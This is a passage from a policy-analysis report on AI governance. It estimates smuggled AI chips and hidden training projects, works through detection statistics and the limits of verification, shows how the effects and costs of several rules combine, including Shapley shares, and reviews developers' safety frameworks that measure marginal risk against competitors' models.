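Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 90,000 H100-equivalents at $35,000 each, or about 180,000 at roughly $18,000 each. The higher price comes from a purchase order in a US prosecution, assuming eight chips per server, and the lower price comes from the largest case in Epoch AI's list. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade records can also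 differ for innocent reasons.

| Estimate | Method | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Extrapolation from known cases | 140,000 chips in 2024 | Smuggling in 2025 |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Separate evidence for 2024 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Average of known cases scaled up and a model of the grey market | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Chips outside China that Chinese customers rent, which is generally legal |
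| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Gap between two countries' trade records | $3.2 billion in 2024 and 2025 | Shipments through other countries |

Prosecutions keep adding to the known cases. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a California businessman with smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At $35,000 a chip, that is at most about 8,500 H100-equivalents. His company is not on Epoch AI's April list, but the charge doesn't justify adding 8,500 to the estimated total. If the allegation is true, the case only reclassifies those chips from undetected to known.

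### From chips to training runs

A stock of smuggled chips is only a capacity to train models. To convert it into training runs, an assessor has to make several assumptions:

runs per year = chips × share used for large runs × operations per chip per year ÷ operations per run

Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed. In a year of continuous use, it would perform about 1.26 × 10^22 operations. Suppose also that each training run takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

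| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Runs per year if 10% of chips do large runs | Runs per year if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 4 | 11 |
| 660,000 | 8 | 25 |
| 1.6 million | 20 | 61 |

The estimates range from 4 to 61 large runs, and would all be a tenth as high if each run were ten times as large. The calculation also assumes that the chips are in large clusters. Epoch AI reports that one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A group of 300 chips would need about 26 years to complete one run of 10^26 operations, so a count of chips without information about who holds them could greatly overstate the number of large runs.

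These runs may also be legal where they take place. For a US licence rule, they mostly represent foreign capacity that could replace runs US developers drop.

### Subtracting what is accounted for

Worldwide, an assessor can start with chip production and subtract the chips whose owners are known. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, according to the paper, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a secret project would be unlikely to hold every missing chip.

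The limit is sensitive to small errors. If the production figure were 5 percent too low, another million chips would be unaccounted for, doubling the remainder. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal what the owner does with it.

Detecting undeclared runs on known chips requires other evidence. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to spot developers who split up their work to avoid regulation. Power readings alone give a much looser limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that such readings can't rule out hidden computing equal to 5.9 to 116 percent of a site's declared capacity, depending on what else inspectors can check.

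A similar subtraction can set an upper limit on the estimate for unreported internal models. The assessor starts with a company's total compute and subtracts what it used to train its released models and serve customers. The remainder is a maximum for unreported training because some of it goes to experiments or sits idle. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's training in 2020, and argues that disclosing such information now would return to earlier norms.

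### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose a licensing authority has two independent lists of unlicensed projects, one from cloud providers and one from whistleblowers. The first contains 12 projects and the second 10, with 6 in common. Since the second list includes 6 of the 12 projects on the first, it seems to catch about half of all projects. Its 10 projects would then be half of a total of 20:

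estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different projects, so the authority knows of 16 and estimates that 4 are unseen.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't make a project more or less likely to be on the other. Developers who take great care to stay hidden may avoid both. Suppose there are 10 such projects in addition to the 20. The lists would still contain 12 and 10 projects with 6 in common, so the formula would still give 20, but the true total would be 30 and 14 projects would be on neither list.

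The estimate can also be too high. If two agencies divide the cases between them, few projects will appear on both lists, and the formula gives a higher estimate of unseen projects when the overlap is smaller.

With numbers this small, one matching error noticeably changes the estimate. If the authority wrongly matched two entries for different projects, the correct overlap would be 5 and the estimated total 24, of which 7 are unseen. If it missed a match, the correct overlap would be 7 and the estimated total about 17, of which 2 are unseen.

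Epoch AI's data on smuggling are not suitable for this method. Of the 12 cases in its table of diverted chips, 5 also appear in its table of resales, because Epoch AI had evidence of both diversion and resale for each of them and entered them in both tables. This overlap cannot be used to estimate how many cases both tables miss.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, may offer a better second list. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to study how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. An assessor could try to match the purchases C4ADS found with shipments in US indictments. The two sources are fairly separate, but large shipments are probably easier to find in both. This would again make the estimate too low.

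### How likely monitoring is to find a secret project

Estimates for secret state projects are based on much less data. No international agreement limits frontier AI development in a way that would let researchers count the violations that monitoring catches. Researchers have to rely on the physical size of the facilities, expert judgment and the history of nuclear arms control.

Large facilities are easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors couldn't rule one out with full confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It also reports that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, the same amount of computing would need only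 10 megawatts after about five and a half years, and around 500 data centres already exceed that capacity. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a project with the same computing power would be as likely to be detected in 2031 as it is today.

Judgments of how well verification would work range from cautious to confident. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), published by the University of Oxford, finds that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find well-hidden data centres with strong security. MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement to halt AI progress, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that one type of secret operation would be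 "highly unlikely" to stay hidden.

None of these judgments is a measured probability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including ways to find covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. An assessor who turns "highly unlikely" into 5 percent should state that the number is their own choice.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear weapons programmes using explicit inputs. It assumes a 5 percent chance each year that a state attempts such a programme, and links this figure to a detection rate of about 90 percent in assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then examines how advances in AI might help states hide their programmes. In this model, the ten-year risk is 26 percent with slower progress in AI and 40 percent with faster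 progress.

If the chance of an attempt is 5 percent each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. If monitoring caught 90 percent of attempts throughout, the chance of at least one escaping detection would be about 5 percent. The model's highest result is therefore the same as if monitoring caught nothing. The starting detection rate matters less than the assumption about how far AI weakens monitoring, and there is little evidence for that assumption.

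The nuclear record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known serious attempts to violate agreements covered by the strongest verification systems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that these systems detected every such attempt and had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors missed some. If there were three attempts, even a system with only a 37 percent chance of detecting each would detect all of them about one time in 20. A successful secret programme would also be missing from the record of known failures. Chips are easier to move than a missile site, so the analogy with AI probably fits large data centres better than small ones.

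### Detection over time

A chance of detection means little without a period. If monitoring has a 15 percent chance of finding a project each quarter, the project has an 85 percent chance of staying hidden through that quarter. Two years contain eight quarters:

share still hidden = (1 − 0.15)^8 = 0.27

If a hidden project has a 15 percent chance of being discovered each quarter, about 52 percent of projects remain hidden after one year, 27 percent after two and 14 percent after three. If the quarterly chance were 10 percent, 43 percent would remain hidden after two years.

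*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for detection that is reliable and comes before a country gains a meaningful advantage. If a dangerous training run takes six months, monitoring with a 15 percent chance of detecting it each quarter finds only 28 percent of such projects before the run ends. An agreement could therefore expose most violations eventually, but too late to prevent the harm.

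The formula also assumes that every project has the same chance of discovery. Suppose half of them have a 30 percent chance each quarter and the other half have none. The average in the first quarter is still 15 percent, but 53 percent of projects remain hidden after two years. Monitoring soon finds the easy ones, so the average chance of discovery falls among those that remain. An assessor who extrapolated from the first few discoveries would underestimate how many projects remain hidden.

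Counts of known cases also understate recent activity more than older activity, because detection takes time. If 3 secret projects start every quarter for two years, and each has a 15 percent chance of being detected in every quarter, including its first, about 12 of the 24 will still be hidden at the end. The oldest projects will have had eight chances of being discovered and the newest only one. The California smuggling case shows a similar delay. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, but the charges came in October 2026. A low number of known cases for 2025 or 2026 is therefore poor evidence that smuggling has declined.

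### Why detected cases also measure enforcement

The number of detected cases depends on how many violations happen and how hard the authorities look:

detected cases = violations × detection rate

If there are 100 violations and investigators find 10 percent of them, they detect 10 cases. If violations fall to 50 and a larger team finds 40 percent, it detects 20 cases, so the number of detected cases doubles even though violations have halved.

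The number of prosecutions is not a reliable measure of chip smuggling. US authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 (he pleaded not guilty), and Taiwan indicted nine people in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. These cases could reflect more smuggling, better investigation or just the time it takes to build a case. Determining whether export controls reduced the number of chips reaching China also requires a forecast of how many would have arrived without them.

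A change in the law can also change the number of violations counted. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department says it will require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five more countries, with an exception for some US-based buyers. An unlicensed shipment that was legal before the change would then count as a violation, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. To compare years, an assessor has to apply one definition to all of them and look for a measure of enforcement effort, such as the number of inspections.

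### Carrying the range into the baseline

In the licence example, suppose the authority discovers 3 unlicensed runs and believes it finds between 25 and 75 percent of such runs. Dividing 3 by the detection rate gives a total of 4 to 12 unlicensed runs. As before, we expect 40 runs without the rule and 36 with it, and each unlicensed run causes 0.8 units more harm than a licensed one.

| Share of unlicensed runs found | Unlicensed runs | Harm with the rule | Effect of the rule |
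|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no hidden runs) | 3 | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| 75% | 4 | 17.6 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| 25% | 12 | 24 | 16 |

An assessor who used only the detected runs would report an effect of 23.2 units, which is above the plausible range of 16 to 22.4. The assessor should report the central estimate of 20.8 with this range, because the harm remaining under the rule could be anything from 17.6 to 24 units.

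Averaging the detection rates before estimating the number of unlicensed runs gives too low an estimate. If rates of 25, 50 and 75 percent are equally likely, they imply 12, 6 and 4 runs, which average 7.3. The average rate of 50 percent implies only 6 runs. The estimates differ because, compared with a 50 percent rate, a 25 percent rate adds 6 runs, while a 75 percent rate removes only 2. Using 7.3 runs instead of 6 lowers the expected effect from 20.8 units to 19.7.

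Some hidden projects belong in both scenarios. Suppose a foreign military has a secret programme that the licence rule can't influence, and its expected harm is between 5 and 20 units. This harm cancels out of the rule's estimated effect only if each calculation uses the same value with and without the rule. An assessor who used the high value without the rule and the low value with it would overstate the benefit by 15 units. The programme still adds 5 to 20 units to the residual risk. For a treaty meant to stop such programmes, the harm would no longer cancel, and the chance of finding them could determine most of the treaty's estimated effect.

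## Adding up the effects of several measures over time

The licence example so far includes only one new rule, but several measures usually apply to frontier AI at once, and a government may want to know their combined effect. Adding the separate estimates usually gives the wrong answer, because each measure changes how much harm is left for the others to prevent. Environmental reviewers have long dealt with a similar problem, although they mostly add up damage rather than reductions in damage.

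### The 1997 handbook

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) is a handbook for estimating the combined effect of one action and all other past, present and expected actions, whoever takes them. The handbook is neither binding nor formal guidance, but its method is clear enough to use here.

Agencies needed the help. The Council cites a study of 89 short environmental reviews from the first half of 1992, of which only 35 mentioned cumulative effects. Nearly half of those 35 gave no evidence for their conclusions. The danger is that many decisions do serious damage together although none of them looks serious alone. More than 400 agencies, for example, may make decisions that affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. (Risk from AI can build up in a similar way through successive model releases.)

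In the handbook's 11-step method, the analyst begins with what the project could harm, such as a river's trout, and then looks for everything else that affects it. Someone assessing an AI governance measure could begin with hospitals' computer systems. The study would then include any model or rule that changes the number of attacks on them, whichever company or government is responsible for it.

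Next, the analyst sets limits in space and time. In the Council's example, the proposed project is a power plant upstream of a trout spawning area. The analyst counts an existing mine and a planned logging site, which affect the same area, but not a nearby farm whose sediment enters the river further downstream. Distance is an even worse guide for AI, since criminals can attack a hospital with a model trained on another continent.

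The period usually matches how long the project's own effects last. It should be longer if effects that have become insignificant on their own could still combine with later ones.

The analyst then lists the other actions. Analysts commonly include only plans that already have funding or an environmental review under way. The Council says this underestimates future activity, because many viable projects are still at an early stage. Including every proposal ever considered would overestimate it. When the analyst is unsure, the Council suggests using several scenarios. It is stricter in a later chapter, *Describing the Affected Environment*, where it accepts agencies' future plans if they rest on authorised plans or permits but excludes highly speculative ones. For AI, using several scenarios seems safer, because a company can announce a data centre and start building it long before an assessor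 finishes a three-year study.

Finally, the analyst estimates the total effect and, if it is too high, looks for ways to change the project. If one project would kill 25 percent of a river's trout and another would kill 10 percent, the two together might kill 35 percent, but the total could also be higher or lower. If the second project kills 10 percent of the trout that survive the first, the total is 32.5 percent. If the first weakens the survivors, the total could be well over 35 percent.

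The Council's example table seems to add up losses incorrectly. Past actions have destroyed 78 percent of the original wetlands. Present actions then destroy 1 percent of existing wetlands a year for five years, the proposed project destroys 0.5 percent, and future actions destroy 1.5 percent a year for ten years. The table gives a total loss of 95 percent. But the later percentages apply only to the 22 percent of wetlands that remain, so they add about 4 points, for a total of roughly 82 percent. An assessor of AI rules can make the same mistake by not checking whether a rule that "cuts incidents by 10 percent" cuts 10 percent of the original number or of the number left after other rules take effect.

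### Seven County and the present law

The definition the handbook explains is no longer in force. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the Council narrowed its rules in 2020 and later restored its original definition of cumulative impacts, but then revoked all its regulations, as described earlier.

On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court also reduced what agencies have to study. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, concerned the Uinta Basin Railway, a proposed line for carrying crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had required the Surface Transportation Board, which approves railways, to consider the environmental effects of projects upstream and downstream of the line. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, holding that the environmental statute does not require an agency to consider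 such projects if they are separate in time or place, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference (SCOTUSblog). Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies need not analyse effects of projects outside their control.

The Council based its September 2025 *Agency NEPA Implementation Guidance* on the decision. As the National Law Review quotes it, the guidance also exempts projects that "would have to be initiated by a third party". This exemption seems to cover the replacement road in the Council's 1981 example.

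Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the Court now asks whether an agency has jurisdiction over an effect instead of whether the effect is foreseeable, and that this erodes cumulative analysis. The Court's approach can be defended on practical grounds. When the Council on Environmental Quality finalised the removal of its regulations, it cited the Court's complaint that agencies afraid of lawsuits were spending ever more time on ever longer documents. Even the 1997 handbook warned that nobody can analyse an action's effects on the universe.

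The ruling doesn't bind AI assessors, but if the chip regulator, the licensing authority and the cloud regulator each studied only the measures they controlled, nobody would estimate the combined effect. A legislature or a national audit office would be better placed to do so.

### Why separate effects don't add up

Suppose the country in the licence example also considers a cloud rule, which would make cloud companies block customers who use AI models to commit crimes. The figures cover three years, as before.

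| Rules in force | Expected harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| Licence rule only | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| Cloud rule only | 28 | 12 |
| Both | 14 | 26 |

The two rules' separate effects add up to 32.8 units of harm prevented, but together the rules prevent only 26. A government that believed the higher figure would expect 7.2 units of harm to remain, when the actual figure is 14.

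Most of the gap arises because the cloud rule, which alone cuts harm by 30 percent, has less harm left to cut once the licence rule is in place. Thirty percent of 40 units is 12, but 30 percent of the 19.2 units left by the licence rule is about 5.8. The effects of the two rules therefore overlap even if the rules require completely different things. In the example, the cloud rule cuts a further 5.2 units, slightly less than 5.8, which could be because some licensed developers already block the same customers.

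This also means that the order matters:

| Order | Credit to the licence rule | Credit to the cloud rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence rule first | 20.8 | 5.2 | 26 |
| Cloud rule first | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Average | 17.4 | 8.6 | 26 |

The first two rows are useful for different decisions. If the licence rule is already law, the cloud rule adds 5.2 units, as a with-law baseline would show. If neither rule exists and the government can adopt only one, it should compare the effect of each rule alone, which is 20.8 units for one and 12 for the other.

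### Dividing the credit

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To calculate it for any number of measures, the assessor lists every possible order, records what each measure adds to those before it, and averages each measure's additions across all the orders.

Shapley proved that only this average meets all four of these conditions. First, the shares add up to the total. Second, measures that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares. Third, a measure that never changes anything gets nothing. Fourth, a measure's shares of separate outcomes add up to its share of the combined outcome. This is convenient for work over several years, because a measure's yearly shares then sum to its share for the whole period.

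The calculation needs a forecast for every combination of measures. Two measures need four forecasts, including one with neither measure in place, and ten need 1,024. An assessor with ten measures will probably have to group them, and the choice of groups can change the result.

A government can use the shares to stop two agencies from claiming the same prevented harm, or to divide a budget between them by an agreed formula. It shouldn't use them to decide which rule to keep. Suppose the licence rule's yearly costs over the period are equivalent to 16 units of harm. Repealing it and keeping the cloud rule would raise harm from 14 to 28, an increase of only 14 units, so repeal would be the better choice on these figures. A government that compared the costs with the licence rule's share of 17.4 would keep the rule, even though no possible decision would change harm by that amount.

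The division also depends on how people count the measures. Suppose a state and the federal government pass identical cloud rules, and either one alone has the full effect. The licence rule gets 20.8 units in the third of possible orders where it comes first and 14 in the rest, so its share falls to about 16.3. The two cloud rules share the other 9.7. Passing the same cloud rule twice has therefore raised its credit from 8.6 to 9.7 without preventing any more harm.

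Giving every order the same weight is also a convention. If the country could never have passed the cloud rule first, an assessor could reasonably leave that order out and credit the licence rule with the full 20.8 units. Evidence can establish the four totals in the table above (40, 19.2, 28 and 14), but it can't establish that 17.4 is the licence rule's true share of the combined effect. An assessor who reports shares should also publish the totals so that readers can divide the credit differently.

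### Measures that work only together

Some measures have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A duty to report dangerous incidents achieves little if nobody has the power to act on the reports, and a regulator with strong powers may not know where to use them without reports. In a hypothetical case, a reporting duty alone would prevent 2 units of harm and enforcement powers alone would prevent 3, but both together would prevent 15.

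If each measure costs the equivalent of 4 units, an assessor who studies them separately will reject both, even though together they cost 8 and prevent 15 units of harm. The same mistake can happen after adoption. If the reporting duty starts a few years before the powers, an early evaluation will find that it costs more than the harm it prevents, and the government may repeal it just before it becomes useful.

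The claims can also add up to more than the measures prevent. Once both measures are in force, removing the reporting duty would let 12 units of harm return, and removing the powers would let 13 return. If each agency claims the harm that would return without its measure, the claims total 25 units, although the two measures together prevent only 15. The Shapley shares are 7 for the reporting duty and 8 for the powers, but they don't show the most useful fact here, that preventing 10 of the 15 units requires both measures.

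US federal policy has a gap of this kind. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) distinguishes finding a risk from acting on it. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, can require reports of AI incidents or has an enforcement mandate for them. Anyone assessing a federal reporting duty should therefore state which enforcement powers the forecast assumes and whether they already exist.

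Not every package deserves the benefit of the doubt, though. Supporters of a weak measure can always say that it will work once some other measure arrives. They should have to name the other measure and explain how it would make theirs work, and the assessor should include the chance that it never arrives. If the reporting duty goes ahead first and there is a 40 percent chance that the powers will follow, the duty's expected effect is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 units, still above its cost of 4. With a 10 percent chance, the expected effect is 3 units, which is below its cost.

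### Delay and permanent reduction

Many AI measures delay something instead of preventing it. Suppose a model would cause 10 units of harm a year once released, and a safety review postpones the release by six months. At any date after the postponed release, total harm is 5 units lower than it would have been without the review. The reduction stays at 5 units because the model still causes 10 units of harm a year after its release.

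A second measure might let the release go ahead on time but lower harm permanently from 10 units a year to 9.

| Years since the original release date | Harm prevented by a six-month delay | Harm prevented by a permanent cut of 1 unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |

The delay looks better than the permanent cut over three years but worse over ten. The delay saves 5 units in total, all in the first year, so an assessor who multiplied that saving by ten would wrongly report 50.

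Even the 5 units of harm that the delay seems to prevent may only be postponed. If the company always withdraws a model three years after release, the model causes 30 units of harm whether it comes out in January or July. With a July release, a study that ends three years after the original date counts 25 units and misses the last 5. The delay does prevent those 5 units if the harm ends on a date that doesn't depend on the release, such as when the vulnerable software is due to be replaced.

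A delay has lasting value when people use the time to prepare. If hospitals spent the six months repairing their systems, and this lowered harm from 10 to 9 units a year once the model came out, the delay would prevent 7.5 units of harm over three years and 14.5 over ten. Spacing out releases can also help. In the 1997 handbook, the Council on Environmental Quality explains that damage accumulates when a second disturbance reaches an ecosystem before it has recovered from the first. Security teams face a similar problem if two powerful models come out in the same month.

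Faster progress after a pause can cancel its benefit. If the pause stops only training, a developer can still buy chips and improve its methods. If it then does the postponed work on top of its normal work, harm might reach 15 units in the first year after the pause. The extra 5 units would exactly cancel the saving, and a second year at that rate would leave the world 5 units worse off. To tell these cases apart, the assessor needs to know whether chips, money or skilled staff limited the developer, and whether the pause affected them.

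Delays from several measures don't always add up either. Suppose a licence review takes six months and an export permit for the chips takes four. If the developer can wait for both at once, the release is six months late and harm falls by 5 units. If it can apply for the permit only after it has the licence, the release is ten months late and harm falls by about 8.3 units. The procedures are the same in both cases, but going through them in sequence is also more expensive for the developer.

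### Compliance costs under several laws

Costs should be added up in the same way as benefits. A large AI developer may have to obey California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act once it takes effect, and the EU AI Act, but much of the same work could help it comply with all three. In an invented example, testing models and writing a safety framework costs a developer $6 million a year, and each law also has its own requirements.

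| | Shared work | Own requirements | Total, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| California law alone | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| New York law alone | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Sum of the three estimates | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| All three laws together | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Even if done honestly, separate studies of the three laws would give a total cost of $25 million, which counts the $6 million of shared work three times. The Shapley method divides that $6 million equally among the laws, so the shares of the total cost are $6 million for the EU law, $4 million for California's and $3 million for New York's. As with benefits, these shares don't show how much a repeal would save. Repealing only the New York law would save $1 million.

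If Congress removed both state laws, this developer would save $3 million, because it would still do the shared work for the EU. An industry group that added the two state estimates would claim a saving of $15 million. A developer with no customers in Europe could save $9 million, but $6 million of that would come from stopping the tests, and the assessor would also have to count any harm the tests would have prevented. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one that required the same shared work and $1 million of its own, either developer would save $2 million.

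These numbers are correct only if no company would test its models without a law. If the first developer would spend $4 million on the shared work anyway, the three laws together cost it $9 million a year, not $13 million.

Laws can also make each other more expensive. Two regulators might want the same test results in incompatible formats, or one might require a developer to publish details that the other wants kept confidential. Studies of a single law leave out the cost of dealing with such conflicts, because it arises only when both laws apply. An assessor can find this cost by asking developers what they spend on all the rules together and comparing that with the sum of each law's separate costs, counting shared work once. Developers have an incentive to overstate their spending, so invoices and records of staff hours are better evidence than a survey.

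Postponing a law by six months saves half a year of recurring costs but doesn't change the yearly costs after that. One-off costs, such as new record-keeping software, usually only move to a later year.

### Monitoring the whole sector

Adding up the effects of separate measures still misses risks that arise from links between companies. Mehta proposes a monitoring system modelled on the banking rules that governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Some of those rules make each bank safer, while others deal with risks that build up across many banks. Mehta argues that AI governance has mostly developed the first kind.

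The proposal covers AI systems that developers use internally. Company staff and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist groups with response plans ready. The clearinghouse would also look for patterns across companies, such as the same method of bypassing a model's safeguards working at two of them. Companies may share cloud providers, training data or software tools, and a fault in any of these could affect several companies at once.

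Suppose two companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.01 percent. If both would come from the same fault in a shared tool, that chance is 1 percent. The expected number of failures is 0.02 in either case, so an assessor who only adds up expected failures will miss the difference, which matters because a country that can handle one failure at a time may not be able to handle two.

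To decide how strict the controls should be, Mehta would score each model and its testing. The main score for how much damage a model could do is:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Mehta scores autonomy and reach from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. This makes totals hard to compare over time. Suppose two models each have 100 units of training compute. The leading one scores 1 for both autonomy and reach, and the other scores 0.5 for both, so the total is 100 + 25 = 125. If the leading model then becomes twice as autonomous, its score is still 1, but the other model's autonomy score falls to 0.25 if the scale is a simple ratio. The total drops to 112.5, although neither model has become safer. Measuring both against a fixed year would avoid this, and the total would rise to 225.

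Mehta would also watch benchmark trends and dangerous-capability tests with thresholds set in advance, which might reveal the change that the score misses. The controls would tighten when capabilities grow quickly and relax when growth slows. Such a system would interact with every other measure in this section. If a licence rule slowed progress, the system's own controls might relax in response, and the rule's net effect would be smaller than a study of the rule alone suggested.

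Nobody has tested the system yet. Mehta presents it as a voluntary pilot, admits that the data for measuring links between AI companies don't exist, and acknowledges the objection that banking-style ratios could give false assurance. Mehta also assumes that the major developers comply, so the system would add little to the estimates of secret projects. For an assessor, the most immediately useful part would be the shared reporting format, because incident reports from different companies are hard to add up while each company decides what to record.

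## Company rules that measure a model's risk against competitors' models

AI companies choose baselines too. When a company decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, it often estimates the model's marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between a situation with the model and a chosen baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

This applies the effect formula to a release instead of a rule. The alternative is to measure absolute risk, the total amount of risk, which is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. It is easier to test whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than without it.

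### Four baselines for one model

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The brief comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London.

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. In an invented example, a small team with basic training has a 4.2 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with a new model's help.

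| Baseline | Chance of success there | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 1% | 3.2 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.5% | 2.7 points |
| The company's previous model | 3% | 1.2 points |
| A competitor's model | 4% | 0.2 points |

All four results are correct. The company could call the increase negligible, and a critic could reply that AI has more than quadrupled the team's chances.

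Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, although it may include technology from 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type they use. They recommend that developers specify the baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

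A post-AI baseline is closer to a no-action scenario. If a competitor has already released its model, that model exists whether or not the company releases its own, so including it in the baseline is not an elementary mistake. But the result covers only one release by one company, so it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable. The comparison also holds competitors' behaviour fixed, even though they may respond.

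### Which companies compare themselves with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause, in the marginal risk section of the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models, subject to several conditions. The changes in that version divided AI safety experts, according to Fortune (2025).

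Anthropic's exception was much narrower at first. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

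The other four are less explicit. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon makes a similar comparison with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

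Under Meta's test, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, the test implies that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because an attacker without one could use the other. It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

This problem also arises in law when several parties contribute to one injury. Williams and colleagues use the analogy of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Precautions at a single mine would not have saved the worker, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero, even though the mines together caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions hold every mine liable anyway.

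### The rewrites of 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had summarised the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

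People disagree about how big a change this is. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replies that the old policy read as unconditional, so making it conditional is a massive change. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, because competitors' behaviour used to matter only as an exception to the general rule and now helps determine the rule itself.

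Under the new policy, Anthropic may decide that the risk from the whole industry is high and still go ahead, partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

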